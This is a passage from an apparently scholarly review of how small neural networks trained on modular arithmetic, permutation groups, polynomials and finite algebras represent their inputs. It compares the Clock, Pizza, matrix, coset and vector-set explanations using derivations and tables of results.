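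A prime modulus has no such divisors, but a circle can narrow the answer in a similar way. On the circle of frequency 15 for p = 59, neighbouring tokens differ by 4, because 15 × 4 is one more than 59. A neuron that responds strongly to 20 therefore also responds to 16 and 24. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. Each circle picks out one run of plausible answers, and combining several circles identifies the correct answer.

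They tested this idea on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to most neurons was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. Across a wide range of training settings, replacing the neurons with such fitted waves did not lower accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, at similar rates in the Clock and Pizza designs. This agrees with their estimate that about log p random frequencies (roughly four for p = 59) are often enough to separate the right answer from the others.

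These results show a real similarity, but the description is too general to tell the two algorithms apart. An approximate coset can be a run of any length, so every neuron whose response is a single wave picks one out, as the paper acknowledges in its proof. The paper also compares its abstract algorithm to a standard search procedure that can be implemented with different data structures. It accepts that the Clock and the Pizza could be different implementations, so at this level of abstraction the unification only redescribes the difference between them.

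A more direct challenge came in December 2025 from largely the same researchers, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. It examines all the neurons for one frequency together, before they apply their ReLU. Each neuron's input is again approximately a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle. The inputs for all pairs (a, b) then fill a flat disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which preserves the positions of a and b separately. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle.

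The researchers applied this analysis to the two models that Zhong and colleagues released. For one frequency in each model, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance and showed a disc. Model B, the published example of a Clock, therefore had a Pizza-like first layer for at least that frequency.

They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. With constant or learned attention, these pairs lay mostly near a = b, as expected when φ and ψ are equal. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two attention designs differed by 0.02 to 0.03. MLPs that received the embeddings side by side learned the torus, and they differed from each attention design by at least 0.17.

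A count of loops and enclosed spaces, in 100 networks of each design and depth, gave a similar result. The first layer usually formed a disc with either kind of attention, and later layers moved towards a circle. (The method can miss small holes and mistake a ring for a disc.)

The study concludes that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice, which goes further than the evidence. The proof that excludes the Clock assumes that every neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. But some neurons in the networks with learned attention also had a component that depends on a + b, and producing that component requires multiplication. The study itself describes attention as a weak source of nonlinearity.

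The two attention designs also still differ on the older tests. They were 0.775 apart on gradient symmetry, a difference labelled very strong in the study's own table, although neither this test nor distance irrelevance could classify every network correctly.

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed for p = 113 has a similar mixture. Attention supplied products for only two of its five key frequencies. For the other three, the MLP received mostly a plain sum of the embeddings, much as it does in a Pizza network.

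Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make a more moderate claim in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*: both transformer designs contain both elements, with Pizza-type neurons in the first layer and Clock-type combinations in later layers and in the logits. On this view, the two names describe stages of one computation. That undermines sorting whole networks into two classes, and labelling Model B "Clock" in particular. But multiplying two positions and averaging them are still different operations, and only averaging loses the answer when the positions are opposite.

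Circular embeddings limit what a decoder can do, because it has to turn two positions on a circle into the angle of a sum. It can do this by multiplying the positions, or by averaging them and then doubling the angle. Models A and B have equally circular embeddings, so we cannot tell from the embeddings which method each model uses.

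## Permutation groups: three readings of the same networks

Researchers disagree about how the decoder uses the embeddings of permutations. Three teams trained networks of the same design to combine permutations of five objects, and all three found the structure of the group in the weights. One team explains the computation as matrix multiplication, another as tests of membership in cosets, and the third as comparisons within a small set of vectors.

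### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

A permutation of the numbers 1 to 5 sends each number to one of the five, with no two going to the same place. The group S5 consists of all 120 such permutations, so its operation table has 14,400 cells. The product ab means "carry out b, then a". If a swaps 1 and 2 and b swaps 2 and 3, then ab sends 3 to 1, but ba sends 3 to 2.

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave 5 in place. Multiplying all its members by one fixed permutation gives a coset. If the fixed permutation is on the left, the coset contains every permutation that sends 5 to one particular number. If it is on the right, the coset contains every permutation that sends one particular number to 5. Either way, the subgroup has five cosets of 24 permutations each.

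Every permutation is a series of swaps. Different series can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are either all even or all odd. The 60 even permutations form another subgroup, A5, and the 60 odd ones are its other coset. If even permutations have sign +1 and odd ones −1, the sign of ab is the sign of a times the sign of b.

### From rotations to representations

Matrices connect permutation groups to modular addition. For a circle of frequency k, let w = 2πk/p and let R(t) be the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle wt. Its rows are (cos wt, −sin wt) and (sin wt, cos wt). Rotating by b and then by a is the same as rotating by a + b, so R(a)R(b) = R(a+b). Comparing the entries on each side gives the two trigonometric identities that Nanda and colleagues found in their network for p = 113.

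The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which for R(t) is 2 cos wt. Therefore

tr[R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹] = 2 cos(w(a+b−c)).

The cosine scores of modular addition are thus traces, up to a factor of 2. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this to all finite groups. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh), and it is irreducible if the matrices can't be split into smaller blocks. The trace of ρ(g) is called its character. For real d × d matrices, the character is at most d and reaches d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. The score tr[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹] is therefore highest when c = ab, and no other c ties with it if ρ gives every element a different matrix.

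For S5, the sign is a representation by 1 × 1 matrices. A larger representation uses 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation. Its character is the number of objects that a permutation keeps in place, minus 1. The standard score for an answer c is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1.

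S5 has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A representation of dimension d assigns each permutation a d × d matrix, and each of the d² entries is a function on the group. The squares of the dimensions add up to 120, so together these functions can describe any embedding of 120 tokens, as sines and cosines can for modular addition. The decomposition is therefore informative only when the embedding is concentrated on a few representations. In a random embedding, the standard representation accounts for about 16/120, or 13%, of the variance, and the sign representation for less than 1%.

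### The matrix reading

Chughtai and colleagues' main network is an MLP with separate embedding matrices for a and b, because their order matters. A linear layer passes both vectors to 128 ReLU neurons, which determine the 120 logits. They trained the network on 40% of the table with weight decay, and it grokked.

Because there is no nonlinearity between the embeddings and the linear layer, they measured the product of the two. Its rank was 17, out of a possible 120 (one independent direction per token). The sign representation explained 6.95% of the variance with one direction, and the standard representation explained 93.0% with the other 16, leaving no measurable variance unexplained.

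The neurons also specialised. Seven carried only the sign, 119 carried only the standard representation, and two were always off. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that depends on ab through the standard representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing. Removing the corresponding sign part raised it only to 0.0009.

From this, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them with its ReLU neurons, and compares the result with every ρ(c). They could show exactly how the neurons multiply only for the sign representation. If s and t are each +1 or −1, then |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st, and two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value. (The paper adds the two terms, which would give the same number for every input.) How the neurons would multiply 4 × 4 matrices remained open.

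### Seven groups and fifty seeds

Chughtai and colleagues then trained MLPs and one-layer transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. In the transformers, they measured the token embeddings. The groups include C113 and C118 (addition modulo 113 and 118), D59 and D61 (the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides), and S6 (the permutations of six objects).

| Group | Elements | Non-trivial irreducible representations | Learned by MLPs | Learned by transformers | Share of transformers' token embeddings explained |
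|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 113 | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 | 95.2% |
| C118 | 118 | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 | 94.1% |
| D59 | 118 | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 | 98.6% |
| D61 | 122 | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 | 98.3% |
| S5 | 120 | 6 | 2–4 | 2 | 99.8% |
| S6 | 720 | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 99.9% |
| A5 | 60 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 97.5% |

The shares are averages over the four seeds, and they count only the representations that each network uses for its logits. They mean most where that number is small. One MLP for A5 used all four non-trivial representations, which would explain over 98% of even a random embedding. (One of the transformer figures for A5 is 101%, so that average is unreliable.)

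The MLPs learned more representations than the transformers. For modular addition, some of the extra representations look like the doubled frequencies of the Pizza algorithm. One MLP for C118 first learned the sign representation and the frequencies 14, 5, 25, 57, 1 and 22. It then added 2, 4, 10, 28 and 50, each of which is twice an earlier frequency (2 × 57 = 114, which is equivalent to 4 because 118 − 114 = 4).

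The representations that networks learned varied with the random seed. Among 50 MLPs of the same design trained on S5, the sign and standard representations were the most common. The other four-dimensional representation (the standard one multiplied by the sign) and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and no network learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn lower-dimensional representations more often, but dimension only loosely predicted which ones appeared. They call the result "weak universality", meaning that the kind of structure a network learns is predictable but the particular representations are not.

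Networks nearly always learned the sign representation first. In the main network it appeared around step 250 and the standard representation around step 50,000, while the test loss fell only between steps 87,000 and 120,000. In runs with other layer sizes, networks that never generalised also learned the sign early. Knowing only whether ab is even or odd still leaves 60 possible answers, so a network can learn some of the group's structure without being able to solve the task.

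### The coset reading

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same architecture 128 times on S5 and 100 times on S6, and looked at individual neurons. A neuron's input before the ReLU is the sum of a number that depends on *a* and a number that depends on *b*. These numbers took only a few distinct values, and all elements of a coset of some subgroup shared the same value.

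There had been hints of this, such as the coset clusters in Power and colleagues' plot of the output layer for S5. Chughtai and colleagues saw similar clusters in a t-SNE plot of the embeddings, but the subgroup changed between runs and they weren't sure the pattern meant anything.

The simplest case is a sign neuron, which computes

ReLU(sign(a) − sign(b)).

It outputs 2 when a is even and b is odd, and 0 in the other three cases. (The paper's list of cases swaps a and b, but its diagram is correct.) If the output is 2, ab must be odd, but if it is 0, ab can be even or odd, because the neuron also outputs 0 when a is odd and b is even. A second neuron with the signs reversed outputs 2 in that case, so the sum of the two outputs is 0 exactly when ab is even.

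Other subgroups need more care, because knowing the cosets of a and b usually doesn't fix the coset of ab. Take a neuron that helps to decide whether ab sends 5 to 1. Suppose that b sends 5 to k and that a sends j to 1. Then ab sends 5 to 1 exactly when j = k. The neuron gives each possible j and k a number:

| Number m | Left value, if a sends m to 1 | Right value, if b sends 5 to m |
|---|---|---|
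| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The left values are constant on cosets of the subgroup that fixes 1, and the right values on cosets of the subgroup that fixes 5. These two subgroups are conjugate, which means that relabelling the objects turns one into the other. The neuron's input is the sum of its two values, 2(k − j), which is 0 exactly when j = k. (Stander and colleagues describe the coset where this happens as the permutations that send 1 to 5. With their own right-to-left order of multiplication, it contains those that send 5 to 1.)

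If the neuron fires, then ab doesn't send 5 to 1, and the output weights favour permutations that also don't. The neuron fires for ten of the 25 combinations of j and k. Another neuron, with the sign of every value reversed, fires for ten more, and neither fires for the five where j = k. There are 25 questions of the form "does ab send this object to that place?", and the answers together identify ab.

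To find out how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues searched the 156 subgroups of S5 and the 1,455 of S6 for the one whose cosets best fitted each neuron. Their score adds up a neuron's variance within each coset and divides the sum by the neuron's total variance, so 0 is a perfect fit. Over 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 0.000001. When they removed every neuron that scored 1 or more, 126 of the 128 S5 networks kept their accuracy, and the other two fell to 98% and 99%.

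They also altered the networks in ways that should help or harm performance if their explanation is correct. Reversing the sign of only the left or only the right values reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both kept it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which removes the need for mirror-image neurons, lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Apart from the sign of the permutation, they found no evidence of representation matrices stored in the embeddings or multiplied by the neurons.

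### The vector-set reading

The coset values in the table above work, but so would many others, some of which would leave the network with hardly any margin for error. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that a small set of vectors that the group permutes determines the values.

The set of vectors extracted from a network trained on S4, the permutations of four objects, forms the four corners of a tetrahedron. For A5, the set forms the twelve corners of an icosahedron. For the standard representation of S5, the vectors are v₁ to v₅, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the matrix of a permutation that sends m to n moves v_m to v_n.

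A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, and all of its neurons share one direction u. Let h_m be the height of v_m along u. The neuron for the pair (v₁, v₅) then receives

h_j − h_k,

where a sends j to 1 and b sends 5 to k, as before. This is the coset neuron from the table, with heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The vectors explain two features of that table: the right values are the left values with the opposite sign, and the five heights add up to zero because the five vectors do.

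The combined effect of all 25 neurons can be worked out by hand. Two different vectors of length 1 in this set have an inner product of −1/4, and a vector's inner product with itself is 1. Up to a common scale, the logit for c comes to

constant − (5/4) Σ_m ReLU(h_g(m) − h_m), where g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

For the right answer, g moves nothing and the sum is zero. If the five heights differ, then for any wrong answer g sends at least one number to a greater height, so the logit is lower. Because the logit depends only on g, the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair a and b.

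Vector sets also explain why some representations are more popular than others:

| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Smallest vector set | Neurons in a complete circuit | Frequency in 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 | Among the most common |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | Among the most common |
| Five-dimensional, first | 5 | 6 | 36 | Less common |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | Less common |
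| Five-dimensional, second | 5 | 10 | 100 | Less common |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

For the second five-dimensional representation, the paper gives a smallest set of 12, but the subgroup it lists has 12 elements and therefore 120/12 = 10 cosets. The six-dimensional circuit wouldn't fit into a layer of 128 neurons, and neither would some combinations that networks did learn. One S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues used four representations whose complete circuits need at least 163 neurons, so some of its circuits must have been incomplete or of another kind.

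### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the three explanations by trying to prove that a trained network is accurate without running it on every input. Their program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the correct answer's logit is above the others. This lead is the same for every input pair, so the program only has to calculate it for one. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be correct on any input where the lead is larger than the possible difference.

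They applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. For 45% of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The program ran in 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to check all 14,400 pairs. This time excludes the search for each network's vectors, which they repeated several times to get the best bound. For about half of the networks, the guarantee was 0%. Many of these networks visibly did not fit the explanation, either because the neurons did not share one direction u or because some pairs of vectors were missing. Such departures were more common for A5, affecting 78% of the networks.

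A proof built on cosets alone never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%, and the matrix reading doesn't explain the ReLU step, so it is not specific enough to build a proof from. Neither result shows that those readings are false. Wu and colleagues note that a successful bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but that a proof can fail to give one simply because its assumptions were too pessimistic.

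They also weakened the case for cosets by repeating the alterations of Stander and colleagues on networks that add modulo 53. A group with a prime number of elements has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group, so exact cosets cannot explain these networks. Yet every alteration changed the loss in the same direction as it had for S5. The coset reading could have failed the test these alterations posed, but passing it doesn't favour cosets over the alternatives.

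### Why finding representations did not settle it

The embeddings alone could not show which reading was correct, because a network built from cosets also produces representations. For permutations of five numbers, there are 25 functions that equal 1 if a permutation sends one given number to another and 0 otherwise. These functions are constant on cosets and are also the entries of the 5 × 5 permutation matrices. Together they span the 16 directions of the standard representation plus a constant. An embedding that stores only membership in these cosets, with the constant removed, therefore lies entirely in the standard representation.

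The neurons' activity was no more decisive. Chughtai and colleagues split the variance of their standard neurons into parts that depend on a alone, on b alone and on ab alone. The same split can be calculated for the coset neuron in the table. For example, the part that depends on ab comes from the neuron's average output, which is 0 when ab sends 5 to 1 and is 2 otherwise.

| Part of the variance | Standard neurons in the main network | Coset neuron from the table |
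|---|---|---|
| Depends on a alone | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Depends on b alone | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Depends on ab alone | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Remainder | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The figures that Chughtai and colleagues presented as evidence of matrix multiplication are thus almost exactly what coset neurons would produce. Coset neurons would also explain why they could recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons, because whether ab sends 5 to 1 is an entry of the permutation matrix of ab. Matrix multiplication finds this entry by adding up five products, one for each number that 5 could pass through on its way to 1, while the coset neuron compares j with k. Both methods give the same entry, so finding it in the network cannot show which method the network used.

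The logits offer a better test. If the network computed traces, the traces should explain nearly all the variance of its logits. They explained 93 to 99% for addition modulo 113 and 118, but only 39 to 85% in the eight S5 networks. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the shortfall to ReLU neurons multiplying imperfectly. The vector-set formula predicts a shortfall even in a perfect network, because its logits depend on the heights as well as on how many objects ab and c send to the same place. With heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the trace explains only 53% of the logits' variance.

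For a single input weight pattern, the vector-set reading adds nothing to the other two. Wu and colleagues prove that a pattern comes from a vector set exactly when it is constant on cosets and lies in one representation, and all 100 of their networks met both conditions. Their reading does add an explanation of how the neurons fit together. It covers only about half of the S5 networks, but on present evidence it is the best account of those.

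The matrix reading nevertheless remains influential. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) builds on it for an operation that is not a group. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studies an infinite group and lists the work of Chughtai and colleagues among studies that gave evidence for the algorithms they proposed.

### Theory for all finite groups

Recent proofs explain part of what the three readings agree on. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that two-layer networks trained to multiply a sequence of group elements, starting from weights close to zero, learn one irreducible representation at a time. The order depends on how strongly each representation is present in the fixed vectors that encode the elements. The S5 networks similarly learned the sign representation long before the standard one, although their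 embeddings were learned rather than fixed.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier work on modular addition to every finite group. It proves that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation. It also proves that, within that representation, a rank-one matrix describes each set of the neuron's weights, and the output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed weights of this form in their trained ReLU networks. For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, such as modular addition, the random starting weights determine which representation a neuron learns, so networks trained from different seeds should learn different selections of representations.

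The proof assumes training on the complete table, so it doesn't cover held-out pairs. It also replaces the ReLU with a square, which could affect which reading is right. The square of a sum contains the product of its two terms. If different neurons used perpendicular directions u, summing these products would give exact entries of ρ(a)ρ(b), and the network really would multiply matrices. In the ReLU networks that Wu and colleagues could explain, all the neurons in a circuit shared the same u, so they could not multiply matrices in this way.

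## Multiplication, polynomials and other algebras

Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime is the same task as addition with the symbols renamed, so one would expect the same circles in the embeddings. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta and colleagues found that the embeddings for addition modulo 97 had a few strong frequencies, while those for multiplication used all frequencies about equally, with stronger cosines than sines. Most of this difference probably comes from the token order used in the Fourier transform.

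### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then return to 1. Every non-zero number is therefore 3 raised to some exponent from 0 to 5, its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 6. For example, 2 has exponent 2 and 6 has exponent 3, so 2 × 6 has exponent 5 and the answer is 5. (Directly, 12 − 7 = 5.)

A number whose powers reach every non-zero number is a generator. Modulo 7, only 3 and 5 are generators, since the powers of 2, for instance, run 1, 2, 4 and then repeat. (AlquBoj and colleagues write that every number except 1 is a generator, which is wrong.)

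The table places the tokens on two circles, with the exponents in the role that the numbers themselves play in addition.

| Token | Exponent | Angle at frequency 1 (degrees) | Angle at frequency 2 (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 120 | 240 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | 4 | 240 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 300 | 240 |
| 6 | 3 | 180 | 0 |

Zero is not a power of 3 and is outside the group, so a network trained on the full table has to handle it separately. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives explicit weights for a two-layer network that does this. One neuron responds whenever either input is zero and supports the answer 0, while the other neurons' weights are cosines of discrete logarithms.

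Learned embeddings let a network arrange the tokens by exponent, even though the input doesn't include the exponents. When AlquBoj and colleagues fed an MLP the two numbers as plain numerical values, it generalised on addition but not on multiplication, whereas with learned embeddings it generalised on both.

### Why a perfect circle can have a flat spectrum

The following is a derivation for ideal embeddings, not a measurement. Write the position of token t on a circle of frequency k in exponent order as a complex number,

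χ(t) = e^(2πik log(t)/(p−1)), with χ(0) = 0,

where log(t) is the exponent of t. Because exponents add, χ(st) = χ(s)χ(t). The ordinary Fourier transform, which lists the tokens in numerical order, gives for frequency j

G_j = Σ_t χ(t) e^(−2πijt/p).

If j is not zero, the product s = jt runs through all the non-zero numbers as t does. Substituting t = s/j gives

G_j = Σ_s χ(s/j) e^(−2πis/p) = G_1 / χ(j).

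Dividing G_1 by χ(j) only rotates it, because χ(j) has length 1, so all the G_j with j ≠ 0 have the same size. These are Gauss sums. Over all j, including 0, the squares |G_j|² add up to p times the sum of |χ(t)|², which is p(p−1). G_0 is zero because the points χ(t) are evenly spaced around the circle, so each of the other p−1 squares equals p and each Gauss sum has size √p.

A perfect circle in exponent order has an exactly flat spectrum in numerical order, with a Gini coefficient of 0. One-hot vectors, which contain no arithmetic, give the same result. Several circles in separate planes also give a flat spectrum, because their strengths at each frequency add.

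The bias towards cosines has a similar explanation. The exponent of −1 is (p−1)/2, so moving from t to −t rotates the point by k half-turns. If k is even, t and −t share a point, as 1 and 6 do in the last column of the table, so the list contains only cosines. If k is odd, t and −t lie opposite each other, and the list contains only sines. Mathematicians call the two cases even and odd characters.

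Even frequencies don't distinguish t from −t, so a network can't rely on them alone, but cosines will dominate if most of its circles have even frequencies. A vector that belongs to token 0 alone also adds equally to the cosines of all frequencies, though its contribution is small unless the vector is much longer than the others.

The derivation also explains why Furuta and colleagues needed two measures of progress. Their Fourier frequency density is the share of cosine and sine components that are more than half as strong as the strongest cosine or sine, respectively. For multiplication it stayed at 1.0 throughout training, as it would for random embeddings or for perfect circles in exponent order. Their Fourier coefficient ratio compares the weaker of the sine and cosine with the stronger at each frequency. It fell as the networks generalised, as expected if even circles were growing.

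### Measurements in exponent order

Doshi and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the multiplication table modulo 97. Its inputs were one-hot vectors, so the first layer's weights served as the embeddings. As the network grokked, these weights became periodic when the inputs were ordered by their exponents as powers of a generator, and neurons concentrated on single frequencies.

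Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, made the comparison for a transformer of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' network. It learned multiplication modulo 113, without zero, from 30% of the pairs. It had memorised them by about step 500 and generalised between steps 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then measured the same weights in both orders:

| Measure | Numerical order | Exponent order |
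|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embeddings | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies, out of 56 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency, out of 512 | 0 | 496 |

Four equal circles alone would give a Gini coefficient of 0.93. Nguyen's value is lower partly because it uses the size of each frequency component rather than its square, which gives more weight to weak residual components. The value in numerical order need not be exactly 0, because Nguyen used a period of 112 there, but the derivation requires 113.

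The four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Three are even, so this network should have a cosine bias in numerical order. Only frequency 47 distinguishes t from −t. Frequency 56, half of 112, has only two points, one for squares modulo 113 and one for non-squares, much like the sign of a permutation.

Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. For p = 113, the mechanism appeared in about 80% of random seeds, which is hard to square with Nguyen's description of it as universal. Nguyen did not remove frequencies to see whether accuracy fell, so the evidence that the network computes with them is indirect. (The paper also describes Doshi and colleagues as having used only the numerical order, but they had reordered the weights two years earlier.)

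Choosing an order after seeing the weights could make almost any matrix look periodic if the search were flexible enough. The exponent order leaves little room for this because the task determines it up to the choice of generator, and a different generator only renames the frequencies.

### Moduli with several prime factors

When the modulus is not prime, some nonzero numbers also have no inverse. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so multiplying by 3 cannot be undone. The numbers fall into classes according to their greatest common divisor with the modulus. For example, 3, 6, 9 and 12 share the divisor 3 with 15, and they form a group under multiplication with 6 as the identity, so 6 × 9 = 54, which is 9 modulo 15. Every class is a group as long as no prime divides the modulus twice.

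*Multiplication Beyond Groups* applies this to a transformer trained on 30% of the multiplication table modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. The numbers in the table, including zero and the others without inverses, fall into eight classes. The largest class contains the 80 numbers with inverses. No single generator produces all 80, so each number needs three exponents. With the tokens ordered by these exponents, 8 of the 79 non-constant frequencies accounted for 97.0% of the strength in this class, compared with about 10% for a flat spectrum. The smaller classes are weaker evidence. In one with ten numbers, 4 of 9 frequencies accounted for 94.3%, but a flat spectrum would give them 44%.

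With the tokens in numerical order, the transform showed some periodic bands that did not match the classes. Divisibility probably explains part of this pattern, because multiples of 3 recur at every third token whatever else the network learns. The study found related patterns in the attention and the logits, but stresses that all its evidence is correlational.

### Polynomials

Furuta and colleagues also trained transformers on polynomials in a and b. They describe many of the resulting embeddings as superpositions of the patterns for simpler operations. Looking at what each token has to contribute accounts for several of them:

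| Operation | Useful quantity for token t | Reported embedding spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b)² | t | A few strong frequencies |
| a² + b² | t² | Mostly cosines, as for multiplication |
| ab + a + b | Exponent of t + 1 | All frequencies, with sines as well |
| a² − b | t² as first input, t as second | Strong frequencies and a cosine bias |
| a² + ab + b² | None that works for each input separately | No sparse pattern |

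The explanations below are again derivations. For a² + b², an ideal embedding puts token t at the angle 2πkt²/p. Completing the square shows that this embedding's ordinary spectrum is also exactly flat. The spectrum contains only cosines because t and −t have the same square. The squares are still added in the ordinary way, which fits the sparse frequencies that Furuta and colleagues found in the weights leading to the logits.

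The expression ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so it is multiplication with every token shifted by one. The shift preserves the amplitude at each frequency but mixes its cosine and sine components. For a² − b, both inputs share one embedding matrix, so the embedding of a token t needs circles for both t² and t.

Among sums of powers aⁿ + bⁿ, the cosine bias was stronger for even n. The symmetry predicts this too, because t and −t have the same nth power only when n is even.

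Doshi and colleagues propose a general condition for learnability. They conjecture that networks can learn a polynomial if it has the form

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)),

where h, g₁ and g₂ can be any functions modulo p. Multiplication fits once zero is set aside, with logarithms for the two inner functions and a power of the generator for h. The other operations in the table fit as well, apart from a² + ab + b².

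This last expression factors modulo 97 into (a − 35b)(a − 61b), although Furuta and colleagues call it non-factorizable and suggest that this is why it is hard. A more likely reason is that each factor contains both a and b. Counting how often each answer occurs shows that the expression can't have Doshi and colleagues' form, even with zero set aside.

The accuracies for a² + ab + b² also need careful reading:

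| Share of the table used for training | Test accuracy, a² + ab + b² | Test accuracy, a² + ab + b² + a |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 47% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 56% | 10% |
| 60% | 65% | 13% |
| 70% | 74% | 17% |

Accuracy in the middle column stays within a few points of the share of training data. As in Manir and Rupa's addition network, reversed training pairs could account for this rather than partial generalisation, because swapping a and b leaves a² + ab + b² unchanged. The extra a in the last column breaks the symmetry, and most of the accuracy disappears.

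When trained on 80% of the table, the networks did generalise on a² + ab + b². Doshi and colleagues' condition may therefore describe which polynomials are easy to learn better than which can be learned at all. For a³ + ab² + b, even training on 90% of the table gave only 18% accuracy. Suitable weights can exist even when training fails to find them, since Doshi and colleagues built networks for arbitrary polynomials by hand, using one part to compute each product and another to add the results.

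For these harder polynomials, nobody knows how to order the tokens when looking for circles. A spectrum without peaks could mean that the network learned no structure, or that the structure needs a description nobody has tried.

### Division and subtraction

Division should be as orderly as multiplication, because it subtracts exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so the exponent of 2/6 is 2 − 3 = −1, which is 5 modulo 6. The answer is therefore 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. This is correct because 6 × 5 = 30, which is 2 modulo 7.

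AlquBoj and colleagues computed spectra for their MLPs' embeddings with the tokens in numerical order. They report clear peaks for addition and multiplication and a more diffuse spectrum for division, which they interpret as a limit of periodic encoding. But clean circles in exponent order would also produce a diffuse spectrum in numerical order, so the result does not show whether the division network had such circles.

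The peaks for multiplication are harder to explain. Perfect circles in separate planes cannot produce them, but circles in overlapping planes could reinforce each other at some frequencies. The paper does not quantify how strong the peaks were.

Furuta and colleagues found that the embeddings for subtraction look much like those for addition, but the rest of the network behaves differently. When they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, the loss was about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for addition but rose to 0.71 for subtraction. Networks with similar embedding spectra can therefore have decoders that depend on different features.

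### Algebras beyond groups

*Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, by Notsawo and colleagues, extends these experiments to operations that may lack an identity, inverses or associativity. A finite-dimensional algebra is a vector space with a multiplication that distributes over addition. The main example, the complex numbers modulo 7, has 49 tokens.

The study also compares two-dimensional algebras modulo 7 by their properties. It reports that associative and commutative algebras without an identity were the easiest to learn, but its classification appears to be wrong. There are 48 possible identities and, for each, 49 possible values for the square of a second basis element. These two choices determine the multiplication table, so 2,352 tables have an identity, while the paper counts 996. All 2,352 are associative and commutative, so 1,356 of the 1,741 tables it lists as having no identity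 must have one.

The study measures structure by testing whether one fixed formula can predict the vector of a product uv from the vectors of u and v. The formula must be bilinear, meaning each predicted coordinate is a weighted sum of products of one coordinate from u's vector and one from v's. The researchers fit the weights by least squares and score the result by the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors. Perfect circles would pass this test because the identities for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) are bilinear.

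The score rose sharply as the networks grokked, except at the transformer's embedding layer, where it stayed almost constant while test accuracy improved. Notsawo and colleagues suspect this is because the input and output layers share their embeddings, so the formula has to turn two vectors from one matrix into a third from the same matrix. They note that some other structure, such as a lower-dimensional one, could still have formed there.

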